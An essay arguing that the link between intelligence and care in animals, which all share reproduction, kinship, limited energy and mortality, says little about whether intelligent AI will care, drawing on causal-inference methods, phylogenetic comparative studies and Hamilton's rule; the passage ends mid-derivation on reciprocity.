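# Reproduction, kinship, metabolism and death as shared causes of intelligence and care in evolved minds

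## The argument and its terms

Apes, elephants, dolphins and humans are among the most intelligent animals known, and they also seem to be among the most caring. Moral philosophers and researchers in animal behaviour have long asked whether intelligence makes an animal care. The question now matters in practice because engineers are building AI systems that are very intelligent but have no animal biology.

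Much of the evidence of care in other species comes from the aftermath of fights. Among chimpanzees, bonobos and Tonkean macaques, bystanders groom the victim or sit in contact with it, which researchers call consolation. Researchers have looked for it in Japanese macaques, baboons and lemurs and not found it. *Monkey see, monkey feel?*, a study of marmosets, adds reports from canids, corvids (the crow family) and elephants, and treats this spread among "big-brained social species" as a sign that consoling may take some brainpower. The evidence for dolphins is different. *Caring animals and the ways we wrong them* lists cetaceans, along with cows, among the animals for which researchers have claimed a form of empathy that involves taking another's perspective. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis* picks out humans, apes, corvids and elephants as highly *social*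 animals that console, which hints that something besides intelligence could explain the pattern.

If cleverness and kindness rise together in animals, one might naturally expect a machine cleverer than any human to be kinder too. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, J. Storrs Hall argues that humans have become better by becoming smarter, so AIs will as well, with the advantage of being free of our animal heritage.

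Many people seem to share the expectation. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, most of them British. Participants read about a machine, "OmegaAI", or in several of the studies a man, "Tom", and then rated what they expected the character to be like. In one study, 695 people read that experts had found the character's intelligence to be either extremely high or very low. Those who read that it was extremely high expected the character to be more moral, whether it was a man or a machine. In another study, 739 people rated a character before and after a breakthrough raised its intelligence from very low to superhuman. Ratings of morality increased after the breakthrough, and more so for the machine.

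People might call a more intelligent character more moral only because they expect it to know the rules better. Myers and Everett therefore measured expected moral competence (knowing norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining a judgment) separately from expected moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). They also told participants to treat intelligence as only the ability to achieve whatever goal the character had. Greater intelligence in this sense does not determine the goal, yet participants still inferred better motives. Among 353 people, the level of intelligence had a very large effect on expected competence (a partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, of 0.50) and a smaller but solid effect on expected motivation (0.16). In a before-and-after version with 362 people, expected motivation rose by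 1.07 standard deviations for the machine and 0.56 for the man.

In the last study, which asked 365 people directly, participants again expected an increase in intelligence to improve a character's motives. Although they expected the character to become more trustworthy, they also expected it to become more dangerous. All these findings come from self-reports about short fictional descriptions, and they concern what people assume, not whether they are right. Myers and Everett suggest that participants may be applying to machines a link between intelligence and good motives that they believe holds among humans, but did not test this explanation.

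### Intelligence, care and final goals

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, predict and solve problems across many situations. Researchers estimate it in animals from batteries of tests or, more crudely, from brain size. The definition deliberately excludes wisdom and goodness. If it included moral insight, intelligent machines would be good by definition, and we would have to ask instead whether very capable machines would be intelligent in that sense. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word in much the same way, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

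A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of two neighbours who learn carpentry, one because he needs a table and the other because she enjoys the work. An onlooker might not be able to tell their motives apart until the table is finished.

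Care is a lasting disposition to promote another's welfare as a final goal, that is, for its own sake. Help given only for the helper's own benefit is not care, even if it looks warm. For example, an owner who feeds a racehorse only for the prize money does not care for it in this sense, and will sell it when it goes lame.

In animals this distinction is hard to observe. A monkey that grooms the victim of a fight may be calming itself, since fights are stressful for onlookers too. *Monkey see, monkey feel?* raises this possibility about the species it lists as consoling others. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) consider an attitude of care mostly inaccessible in creatures that cannot talk, so they use measurable criteria instead, such as how flexibly the animal responds to another's distress. In *Caring animals and care ethics*, Wrage (2022) separates "caring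 about" another, an inner state, from "caring for" it, the behaviour that state motivates, and requires the motive to be an emotion. The definition used here keeps the inner state but does not require an emotion. Requiring one would turn the question about machines into a question about whether they have feelings, which would have to be settled before anyone could ask what they want.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom, who named the thesis, pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. His examples include an extremely intelligent AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not be able to have complicated motives, and a mind with a strong desire to be unintelligent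 may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version that covers only highly intelligent agents, and questions whether getting better at chess would ever lead a chess computer to start feeding the hungry.

The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so finding that intelligence and goodness go together in every mind anyone has met would not refute it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states it with suitable modesty, saying that training a very capable system does not *guarantee* that it will have human welfare, or anything else in particular, as a final goal. Myers and Everett accept that the more capable of today's AI models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this mostly to the safety training that developers add. Some reject the thesis itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*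 (2026) does so on the ground that knowledge and values evolved together in living things.

### The four shared conditions

Every organism on Earth comes from a line of organisms that reproduce, have kin, live on limited energy and die. Charles Darwin gives an example of each in a single chapter of *The Descent of Man*.

- Reproduction: a bird, normally so active, sits on her eggs day after day. Darwin supposed that a strong inward satisfaction must keep her there.
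- Kin structure, meaning who is related to whom and who lives alongside whom: worker bees kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill their daughters. Kinship can evidently favour killing as well as care.
- Metabolic limits: an animal gets hungry, and food that it gives away is food it does not eat.
- Mortality: where animals gain by living close together, those that care least for their companions and live alone die in greater numbers. Deaths of this kind change which dispositions the next generation inherits.

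The conditions apply to lineages, and an individual can lack one of them. A sterile worker bee has no offspring, but all her ancestors reproduced.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every animal in which anyone has observed intelligence and care together belongs to a lineage subject to all four conditions.
2. Each condition could have produced care, or intelligence, or both.
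3. No comparison among organisms includes a case without the conditions, because no such organism exists.
4. Engineered AI, which comes from design and training rather than from biological descent, may lack some or all of them.
5. So the link between intelligence and care among organisms is weak evidence about whether an intelligent AI will care.

Bostrom gives an early, informal version of the argument. An intelligent alien that had evolved would probably have motives related to food, energy, injury, reproduction and protecting its offspring. If its species were social, it might well be loyal to its group and resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things. On this view, the alien's motives would be more like ours than those of a computer program we wrote ourselves.

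Some steps of the argument are more secure than others. It is close to a truism that all organisms reproduce, have kin, need energy and belong to mortal lines. The four conditions are therefore a constant background rather than a confounder in the strict sense, since a confounder has to vary from case to case. The claim that these conditions could produce care or intelligence is biological and could prove false. If kinship, for example, had nothing to do with why animals care, a machine's lack of kin would be no reason to doubt that the machine would care. The argument requires only a serious possibility that the conditions are responsible, not proof. What engineered AI lacks is even less certain, which is why the argument is worded with "may".

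The word "weak" in the conclusion can be made more exact. Take two hypotheses. On one, intelligence itself produces care. On the other, the shared conditions produce both, and intelligence by itself does nothing for care. Observing clever, caring animals changes the odds between the two by this rule:

new odds = old odds × P(pattern | intelligence produces care) ÷ P(pattern | shared conditions produce both)

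Both hypotheses lead us to expect roughly the pattern we see, so the likelihood ratio is near one and the odds hardly change. But the hypotheses differ sharply about machines, which is the case people want to know about. The pattern is still weak evidence, because it counts against a third idea, that intelligence and care are unconnected and merely coincide in a few famous species.

The argument leaves open whether AI will care. A machine might come to care in a way no animal did, through deliberate design or through training on human writing. Care might even follow from intelligence itself. Someone who agrees with Socrates that virtue is a kind of knowledge has a reason to expect clever machines to behave well. That reason does not depend on evidence from animals, so the five steps do not count against it. The five steps also apply equally to unpleasant traits. If animal tenderness is a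 poor guide to machines, so are animal greed and the animal fear of death.

### Intellect as the developer of care

Darwin published the central idea in 1871, in the first edition of *The Descent of Man*. He thought it highly probable that "any animal whatever, endowed with well-marked social instincts" would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellectual powers had developed about as far as ours. In the second edition, of 1874, he added that the social instincts include "the parental and filial affections". The addition matters here because it makes the bond between parent and young one of the things an animal must have before intellect can give it a conscience. Darwin thought this bond was the basis of the social instincts in general, and he inferred that natural selection had largely produced it, though he admitted that nobody knew the steps.

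The mechanism he proposed depends on memory. Social instincts are always present in an animal that lives in company, whereas hunger or the desire for revenge is strong for a time and fades once satisfied. A creature with little memory follows the stronger impulse and thinks no more about it, but one with an active mind cannot help going back over what it did. It compares the faded impulse with a sympathy that has not faded, feels regret, and resolves to act differently next time. Language then lets the group make its wishes known, and habit strengthens the whole process.

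Darwin gives the example of a swallow that deserts her nestlings in autumn because her urge to migrate has overcome her urge to feed them. He wrote that if she had a powerful mind, she would feel an agony of remorse at the end of the journey, unable to stop picturing her young dying of cold and hunger in the north. Her intellect would let her picture them, but the picture would be painful because she was already attached to them. A bird with the same intellect but no maternal instinct could remember the nest in perfect detail without feeling anything.

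In this sense, intelligence develops care but is not its source. Darwin also considered a person without sympathy or any lasting social instinct. Such a person could still behave well, out of fear of punishment or because they calculated that regard for others would serve their own interests in the long run. That is instrumental help, and more intelligence would only make the calculation more accurate.

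On this account, the content of conscience also depends on how a species lives. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and no one would think of interfering. These people would be as intelligent as we are and would have a real sense of right and wrong. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder way of limiting the population. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had limited theirs by killing infant girls, among other methods. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that general acceptance of the theory would end human virtue. Darwin hoped that few people's belief in virtue was so weak.

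Darwin's own chapter gives reason to take Sidgwick's bee a little more seriously than Darwin did. He argued that as small tribes joined into larger communities, the simplest reasoning would lead each person to extend sympathy to the whole nation, strangers included, and that only an artificial barrier would then keep it from reaching all nations and races. Sympathy for animals was one of the last moral acquisitions. Intellect therefore has a large role in Darwin's theory, and a cleverer bee might come to pity her brothers if hive life had left her some sympathy to extend.

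## Why comparison cannot test a cause that every case shares

Parenthood might explain both the intelligence and the care of elephants. Researchers can measure and adjust for the amount of energy that parents give their young, because it differs between species, but they cannot adjust for descent from parents, because every animal has it. People tend to call both of these "confounders", which makes it look as though better data on more species would show whether descent from parents explains intelligence and care.

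### Causes that vary among species

Parental investment, lifespan and relatedness among companions all vary across species. A cod releases millions of eggs and leaves them, while a pair of albatrosses raises one chick at a time. Heavy investment could favour intelligence, since well-fed young have the energy to grow large brains. It could also favour care, since parents that feed their young for months need a lasting motive to do it. Intelligence and care would then rise together across species even if neither affected the other.

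A small example makes this exact. Let P stand for parental investment, and suppose that

intelligence = P + noise

care = P + separate noise

where P and the two noise terms are independent of one another and each has a variance of 1. Intelligence then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and so does care. All they share is P, so their covariance is 1. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, or 1 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 0.5. Anyone who plotted care against intelligence for a few hundred such species would see a clear upward trend.

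Among species with the same value of P, intelligence and care each vary only because of their own noise, so the correlation between them is zero. Multiple regression on all the species gives the same result. If P is left out, each extra unit of intelligence appears to add half a unit of care. Including P reduces the coefficient on intelligence to zero and gives P a coefficient of 1.

Biologists use this logic in phylogenetic path analysis, which tests causal diagrams on species data. *phylopath*, a paper describing software for the method, gives the example of a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. If the diagram is right, A should add nothing to a prediction of C once B is in the regression. The example also shows a limit of the method. If intelligence led to more parental investment, and investment led to care, the correlation between intelligence and care would vanish in the same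 way when investment was held fixed. A vanishing correlation therefore counts against a direct effect of intelligence on care, but not an indirect one. *A Guided Tour of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods for Studying Trait Evolution* (Cornwallis and Griffin 2024) explains that researchers can sometimes infer the direction of causation by reconstructing which trait changed first.

Adjustment of this kind can overturn familiar conclusions. Von Hardenberg and Gonzalez-Voyer (2025), in *PhyBaSE*, fitted several causal relationships together and got results that challenge the social brain hypothesis, the idea that life in large groups drove the evolution of large brains. They found support for an effect of body size on group size and an effect of brain size on lifespan. A newer method, in *Trait coevolution and causal inference using generalized dynamic phylogenetic models* (2026), can also handle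 missing data, measurement error and traits that nobody has measured directly. Real data are much messier than the example with P, and regressions on brain size have their own biases, but the problem is tractable because some species have high P and others have low P.

### A cause that never varies

Let R stand for descent from a line of reproducing, mortal organisms with kin and limited energy. R is 1 for anything with such ancestors and 0 for anything without them. Let I stand for intelligence, and suppose that

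care = bI + dIR + eR

Here b is the care that each unit of intelligence brings by itself, d is the extra care that each unit brings in something with biological ancestors, and e is the care that ancestry brings whatever the level of intelligence. Every organism has R = 1, so among organisms the equation reduces to

care = (b + d)I + e

If biologists measured every species on Earth without error and found that care rises by exactly 0.5 for each unit of intelligence, they would know that b + d = 0.5. They would still not know b, which determines how intelligence affects care in something without ancestors. The table gives three of the infinitely many pairs of b and d that add up to 0.5.

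| What is true | b | d | Care in organisms (R = 1) | Care without biological ancestry (R = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence produces care by itself | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5I + e | 0.5I |
| Intelligence produces care only in things with biological ancestry | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5I + e | 0 |
| Intelligence erodes care, and ancestry more than makes up for it | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5I + e | −0.5I |

An animal with intelligence 2 has care 1 + e in every row. A machine with intelligence 10 has care 5, 0 or −5, depending on the row. A negative number means that the machine cares less than an unintelligent machine would.

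Darwin's remorseful swallow belongs in the middle row, since she applies her intellect to an attachment she inherited. The bottom row is coherent, though it may look perverse. A better planner is better at noticing when kindness does not benefit it, and in animals a strong attachment to their young could lead them to use the same planning ability on the young's behalf.

The term e has the same problem. The equation sets care to zero for a machine with no intelligence. If everything had some baseline amount of care, a, whatever its ancestry, data from organisms would determine only the sum a + e. The problem remains if the relationship is not linear, because any curve relating intelligence to care in organisms is compatible with any curve where R = 0.

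By the odds rule given earlier, the likelihood ratio between any two rows is exactly one, so no observation of intelligence and care in organisms can shift the odds between them.

### Why more species do not help

Suppose that a study of 50 species estimates the slope at 0.5, give or take 0.2. With equally good data on 5,000 species, the margin would shrink to about 0.02. In both cases the slope is an estimate of b + d, and adding species cannot separate b from d, because I and I × R have the same value for every species.

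Epidemiologists know this problem. If everyone in a country smoked the same number of cigarettes, comparing people with and without lung cancer would reveal only differences in susceptibility, such as genes, and researchers might conclude that the disease was hereditary. They could avoid the error by looking at a country where fewer people smoked. Biologists can't make a similar comparison, because every evolved mind shares the causes they want to test. AI systems would count as cases with R = 0, but developers train them on human writing and then train them again to behave well, so they differ from animals in far more than ancestry.

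Estimating the effect of any cause requires cases at each level of it, a condition called positivity. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) states the condition in terms of probability: for every combination of background characteristics found in the population, the chance of being exposed to the cause and the chance of not being exposed must both be above zero. A sample may fail this condition by chance, because it happens to include no unexposed people of a certain kind, and a larger sample may then fix the problem. But no sample is large enough to estimate the average effect of pregnancy on heart disease across all residents of the United States, because many of them cannot become pregnant. The paper classes chance gaps as a problem of estimation and impossible exposures as a problem of identification, meaning that even unlimited data would leave the answer open.

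Data alone may not show whether a comparison group is missing by chance or because of a rule. In an invented table from Zivich and colleagues, one group contains 15 treated people and no untreated ones, which could be an accident of sampling or the result of a rule that everyone in that group gets treatment. Only background knowledge can settle which it is. For biological ancestry, that knowledge is about as firm as it can be, since nobody expects to find an animal that had no ancestors.

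When positivity fails, researchers can narrow the population, for example to people who could become pregnant, or change the question to one that the data can answer. These remedies work only if the cause varies somewhere. Zivich and colleagues point out that if it varies nowhere, researchers can identify only the average outcome under actual conditions. For R, this means that comparing species can reveal a good deal about how intelligence and care go together in organisms, but nothing about what would happen to either without the ancestry.

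Another option is to calculate a range instead of a single answer, which statisticians call partial identification. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) develops this approach for policies that would push an exposure to values the observed data could never have produced. If we know only that b + d = 0.5, b could be any number. If we assume that ancestry never weakens the link between intelligence and care (d is at least 0), b is at most 0.5. If we also assume that intelligence by itself never reduces care, b is between 0 and 0.5. Even with these two assumptions about R, the range includes zero.

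Bulbulia (2024) explains in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, a guide for researchers in the evolutionary human sciences, that causal inference requires positivity as well as the absence of confounding. Where positivity fails, observations cannot support a causal conclusion even if nothing confounds them. A biologist could adjust perfectly for parental investment, lifespan and relatedness and still be unable to estimate the effect of biological ancestry.

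### Carrying a result to a new population

One could also describe the move from animals to machines as applying a finding from one population to another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives formal conditions under which this is legitimate. It starts from the definition that a causal question is identifiable, under a given set of assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also give the same answer. The rows of the table above satisfy the same equation and produce the same data among organisms but give different answers for machines, so the question about machines is not identifiable.

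Their simplest example of a successful transfer concerns two cities. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the solution is to reweight:

effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

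Suppose the treatment benefits young people by 2 units and old people by 4. If half of Los Angeles is young, the average effect there is 3. If a quarter of New York is young, the average effect there is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5.

The formula depends entirely on the assumption about people of the same age. Pearl and Bareinboim change one detail to show how easily such an assumption can fail. In their example, the trial records language skill, which rises with age but has no effect on the treatment, instead of age itself, and skill differs between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies without adjustment if New Yorkers learn languages younger and the ages are the same, but not if New Yorkers are older. The recorded data can be identical in both situations, so choosing the right procedure requires knowing why skill differs between the cities.

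They draw a causal diagram and mark each mechanism that might differ between the populations. They assume that the unmarked mechanisms work the same way in both. If every mechanism is marked, nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

For animals and machines, the marker has to go on care itself, because biological ancestry may have shaped the process that turns intelligence into care. The animal finding could still apply to machines if researchers measured a set of traits that captured all of ancestry's effect on care. If ancestry affected care only through how much distress an individual feels at the distress of others, for example, researchers could score animals and machines on that trait and use animals with the same score as a machine to predict how much the machine would care. But they would have to know that ancestry affected care in no other way, which comparing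 animals cannot establish. They would also need animals that scored the same as the machine, and there might be none if the machine scored zero.

### What phylogenetic regression corrects

Biologists who compare species already correct for shared ancestry, but this correction cannot test a cause that every species shares. Related species inherit many of the same traits, so 40 species do not necessarily provide 40 independent pieces of evidence. In a worst case that Joseph Felsenstein described in 1985, the 40 species fall into two groups of close relatives and provide only one independent comparison. Cornwallis and Griffin cite a check of 566 relationships between traits, from 65 studies, which found stronger relationships and lower p-values when species were treated as independent than when the analysis allowed for their family tree. Phylogenetic regression allows for the tree by treating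 the unexplained parts of two species' values as correlated, and more so the more closely related the species are. In Felsenstein's own method, which is equivalent under the usual assumptions, the researcher subtracts the value on one branch from the value on the other at each fork in the tree, then checks whether large differences in intelligence go with large differences in care. R is 1 in every species, so its difference at every fork is 1 − 1 = 0. Phylogenetic regression therefore gives a better estimate of b + d, with a more realistic margin of error, but cannot show how much of that sum is b and how much is d.

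The same reasoning suggests that it is better to count evidence by the number of times a trait has independently changed, which Gardner and Organ (2021) call the evolutionary sample size in *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis*. For example, thousands of mammal species have both hair and mammary glands, but each trait evolved only once, so we have only a single event from which to judge whether their evolution was correlated. A commonly used statistical model nonetheless supports correlated evolution.

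*Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* (Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell, 2018) shows how a comparison can seem to support a connection between traits that each evolved only once. Its example is milk and middle-ear bones, which both arose on the branch leading to mammals. If that branch has length t and the whole tree has length T, the chance that two unconnected traits, each arising once at a random place, both land on the branch is (t/T)². If one trait always brings the other with it, the chance is t/T. The evidence for a connection is the ratio of the second chance to the first, T/t. When the branch makes up a hundredth of the tree, the result is 100 times as likely if the traits are connected. Adding enough lizards, fish and insects to double the length of the tree raises the ratio to 200, although milk and middle-ear bones have still evolved only once each.

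Traits that vary continuously, such as brain size, are open to the same error. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two unrelated traits on an evolutionary tree with two main groups. They gave the ancestor of one group a single large jump in each trait, with the size and direction of each jump drawn independently. A phylogenetic analysis reported a significant relationship more often when the jumps were larger relative to ordinary evolutionary change. For example, if the ancestor of apes had become much more intelligent and much more caring for unrelated reasons, its living descendants would make the two traits look linked.

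Comparison can at least detect a one-off event on a single branch, because species on the other branches did not go through it. In 2009 Scales and colleagues concluded from 22 lizard species that how a lizard escapes predators shapes the make-up of its muscles. Horned lizards rely on camouflage, can squirt blood from their eye sockets, and are unusual in many other ways, so Uyeda and colleagues suspected that they were driving the result. They refitted the data with a model that also allowed unexplained jumps anywhere on the tree, and found one well-supported jump, on the branch leading to horned lizards. The data still supported the original explanation, but less strongly than they had seemed to.

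In *Characterizing and mitigating confounding by unreplicated evolutionary events in phylogenetic regression*, Wang, Edge and colleagues (2025) propose the more general remedy of adding variables that represent the main patterns of relatedness in the tree. When they tried this on gene activity in cichlid fishes, it probably reduced false positives. All these corrections depend on differences between branches. Hair has an evolutionary sample size of one, but reproduction, kinship, the need for energy and death have a sample size of zero, because they were all in place before the oldest fork in the tree of life.

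Uyeda and colleagues write in their closing remarks that anyone who wants to know whether milk and middle-ear bones go together must also specify "in what organisms?" They clearly do in organisms that exist, and nobody needs statistics to see it. But living mammals are a very poor sample of the hypothetical organisms that might evolve one or the other, and an engineered AI is further from that sample than any hypothetical mammal.

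### When extrapolation works

This reasoning still allows some conclusions about unobserved conditions, provided the mechanisms involved are understood. Astronomers can calculate the temperature at the centre of the Sun, where no instrument has been, because they know how gravity, gas pressure and nuclear reactions work and have tested each of them elsewhere. They could not find it by extrapolating from temperatures measured near the Earth.

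A more promising version of the objection is that the four conditions come in degrees. Some animals live among close relatives and others among strangers, and some feed their young for years while others never meet them. If the link between intelligence and care weakened as parental investment fell, one could extrapolate the trend to zero investment. Suppose the slope between intelligence and care were 0.5 in species with the heaviest investment (scored as 1) and 0.35 in species with light investment (scored as 0.4). A straight line through those points reaches 0.25 at zero investment, which would suggest that half the slope seen in the heaviest investors does not depend on parental investment.

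Such a trend would be worth knowing, and is probably the most that comparison can contribute. But extrapolating from it assumes that the line stays straight where there are no data, and that a low score is a step towards having no ancestry. A fish that abandons its eggs still comes from a lineage in which selection has favoured whatever left more descendants, and an animal living among strangers may have inherited its dispositions from ancestors that lived among kin. Every point on the scale of investment, including zero, is a case where R = 1.

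Medical researchers face a milder form of the same choice. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) took a trial of ways to encourage testing for sexually transmitted infections and removed the women from it. Among the 1,016 men who remained, 53% of those offered home test kits got tested within six weeks, compared with 21% of those directed to a walk-in clinic. The researchers then tried to predict the effect at a clinic where 57% of patients were women. They could limit the answer to men, assume that women respond as men do, or use a simulation model to add outside knowledge about women, from other studies or experts, and state its uncertainty. Only the third approach accurately predicted the effect for the whole clinic, and only when the simulation model was carefully chosen.

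Zivich and colleagues argue that adding outside knowledge, though the most complicated of these choices, assumes less than the others, because ignoring the difference between men and women amounts to using a simulation model in which the difference is known to be exactly zero. Anyone who expects a clever machine to be kind because clever animals are kind likewise assumes that d = 0, which is a strong claim about biology even when nobody states it.

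Outside knowledge about care has to come from theory and experiment. Gardner and Organ recommend that researchers studying historical questions rely more on evidence from other fields when a comparison rests on very few events. Research on wood-rotting fungi shows how well this can work. About 290 million years ago, some fungi evolved enzymes that break down lignin, the tough material in wood, around the time coal stopped forming in large amounts. Cornwallis and Griffin describe how researchers used the family tree to infer the make-up of the extinct enzymes, had bacteria produce them, and measured how well they broke down wood. Experimenters can also study care outside the observed range, for example in simulations that set relatedness to zero.

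Such work would provide the second equation that comparison lacks. If theory and experiment showed that ancestral mechanisms account for 0.4 of the slope of 0.5, then b would be 0.1, and intelligence by itself would increase care slightly. If those mechanisms accounted for the whole slope, b would be zero. The equation has no term, however, for care that engineers put in on purpose.

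## Evolutionary theory: how reproduction, kinship and death favour care

Biologists have explained in some detail how natural selection can favour an animal that gives up food, time or safety to help another. Their models provide some knowledge that comparing species cannot, because a theorist can set relatedness or lifespan to any value, including values that no living animal has.

The models have to explain how helping can last even though the act itself reduces the helper's reproduction. Suppose that animals meet at random, and that some always help and others never do. Helping reduces the giver's offspring by c and increases the receiver's by b. (This b is unrelated to the coefficient b in the earlier equation for care.) If a fraction p of the population helps, an average meeting changes a helper's number of offspring by pb − c and a non-helper's by pb. Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby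 (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, follow such a population over many generations. The non-helpers always leave more young, and eventually only they remain. For helping to last, its benefits must go mainly to others with the same disposition to help. Relatives are likely to have inherited this disposition, and partners show it by returning favours.

### Hamilton's rule

The British biologist William Hamilton published the rule for relatives in 1964. Imagine a new gene that makes an animal give some food to its brother. If the animal had eaten the food, it would have raised c more offspring, and the food lets the brother raise b more. The chance that the brother inherited the same gene is one half, so on average the gift gains the gene half of b and loses it c. For any relative the chance is r, the relatedness, and the gene spreads when

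rb > c

Relatedness (r) counts only genetic sharing above the population average. A gene that causes helping does not become more common relative to its alternatives if the animals helped are no more likely than average to carry it.

If b = 3 and c = 1, rb for a full sibling is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours the gift. For a first cousin, r is one eighth, so rb is 0.375 and selection favours keeping the food. The cousin would have to gain more than 8 for selection to favour the same gift. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have said that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the expected genetic gain would equal the loss from his own death.

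Cosmides and colleagues explain why selection favours helping a relative only when the benefit to the relative (b), multiplied by their relatedness (r), exceeds the cost to the helper (c). Helping whenever b is greater than c would increase the family's total number of young, but it can reduce the number of copies of a gene for helping. Siblings have an r of 0.5, so if b is 1.5 and c is 1, the gene gains 0.75 copies through the sibling and loses 1 through the helper. An animal that discounts the benefit by r refuses in this case but helps when b is 3. Over many generations, its descendants replace both those that never help and those that help too readily.

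The rule also predicts quarrels, as the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974. Suppose you could do something that would benefit your sister by 5 units. You would be inclined to do it if you lost less than 2.5 units. Your mother is equally related to both of you, so she would want you to do it if you lost less than 5. Your sister gives your losses half the weight of her own gains, so she would want you to do it if you lost less than 10. If you stood to lose 4, your mother and sister would both want you to do it, but you would not want to. Cosmides and colleagues note that the mother is even-handed because she is equally related to her children, so she need not be wiser than they are.

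Hamilton's rule describes which dispositions spread, not what animals think about. A mother who feeds her infant is not trying to spread her genes, and no mind could work out which of today's actions will leave the most descendants decades from now. Selection can only favour motives that tended to have that result in the past, and one simple motive that did is wanting the infant to thrive. Selection can therefore produce an animal that has another's welfare as a final goal. It can also produce caregiving without such a goal, and a worker ant may feed larvae all her life without wanting anything.

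The rule has an effect only where relatives meet. Clams release millions of eggs and sperm into the sea, and the few young that survive are so scattered that siblings never meet, so selection could not favour kindness between them. The cost c also depends on circumstances. Giving food away has a cost because energy is limited, and this limit also constrains intelligence because brains use a lot of energy.

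A more intelligent animal can recognise its relatives more reliably, notice sooner that one of them is hungry, and find better food for it, all of which increase b. If b rises from 3 to 9, helping even a cousin is favoured, since rb is then 9 ÷ 8, which is more than 1. For a stranger, though, r is zero, so rb remains zero however large b becomes. Intelligence therefore strengthens the effect of kinship, as in the middle row of the earlier table, where it produces care only in combination with biological ancestry.

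### Parental investment

In 1972, Trivers defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving and reproducing, while reducing what the parent can do for its other offspring. Because a parent is equally related to all its young, whether selection favours an investment depends only on how much one offspring gains compared with how much the others lose. If feeding a sickly chick would raise its chance of survival from 0 to 0.2, but would exhaust the parent so much that it could expect to raise 0.5 fewer chicks next year, selection favours letting the chick die.

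The same reasoning covers animals that have no stake in a particular infant. Male lions usually hold a pride for only two or three years before rivals drive them out. A lioness with dependent cubs may not mate again until they are more than eighteen months old, but if she loses them she can be ready to mate within weeks. Males that take over a pride often kill the cubs they find there. A newcomer is unrelated to these cubs, so their deaths do not reduce his reproductive success, and he can father his own cubs before the next rivals arrive. He will tolerate his own cubs and defend them against other males. Both the killing and the care increase his reproductive success, and making him better at predicting when a lioness will next be fertile would not make him gentler.

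Mothers abandon their own young as well. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, the anthropologist Hrdy (2001) describes Paris in 1780, where women other than the mother nursed about 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born that year. About 80% of babies survived if their mother or a live-in nurse fed them, compared with 60 to 70% of those whose parents sent them away to a nurse through the city's official bureau. Historians such as Elisabeth Badinter took this as evidence that maternal love is a product of culture. Hrdy accepts the numbers but thinks the conclusion is wrong. Most of the families depended on the wife's labour to keep a shop or other business going, and a mother's responses can be innate and still vary with her circumstances.

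Other ape mothers are more devoted than human mothers, or at least less discriminating. Hrdy reports that in many thousands of hours of observation nobody had seen a wild monkey or ape mother deliberately injure her infant, and that abandonment was extremely rare except among humans and among marmosets, tamarins and their close relatives. Mothers in all these species depend on others to help raise their young. In *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, Hrdy and Burkart (2020) suggest that this dependence made mothers sensitive to how much help was available and to signs of whether a baby was likely to survive. Human babies are about 10 to 14% fat at birth, compared with 3 to 4% for chimpanzees, and they think this plumpness may have evolved partly to signal health. Much of this is conjecture about ancestors no one can observe, but it fits the theory and implies that humans, the most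 intelligent apes, have some of the most conditional maternal care.

Selective care can still be care in the sense used here. A woman who gives up one baby in a famine may love the next for its own sake for the rest of her life. Natural selection has influenced the conditions under which attachment forms, but the attachment can still be sincere. A more intelligent parent can judge those conditions better, which helps the young she keeps but may harm the one she gives up.

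### Reciprocity

Unrelated animals can also benefit from helping each other if they meet repeatedly. Suppose that at each meeting both partners can help, at a cost of c, and that each gains b if the other does. After every meeting there is a chance w that the two will meet again, so the expected number of meetings is 1 ÷ (1 − w). One partner plays tit-for-tat, which means helping at the first meeting and then doing whatever the other did last time. If the other partner helps throughout, it can expect to earn (b − c) ÷ (1 − w). If it never helps, it gets b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when

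(b − c) ÷ (1 − w) ≥ b

which simplifies to

w ≥ c ÷ b

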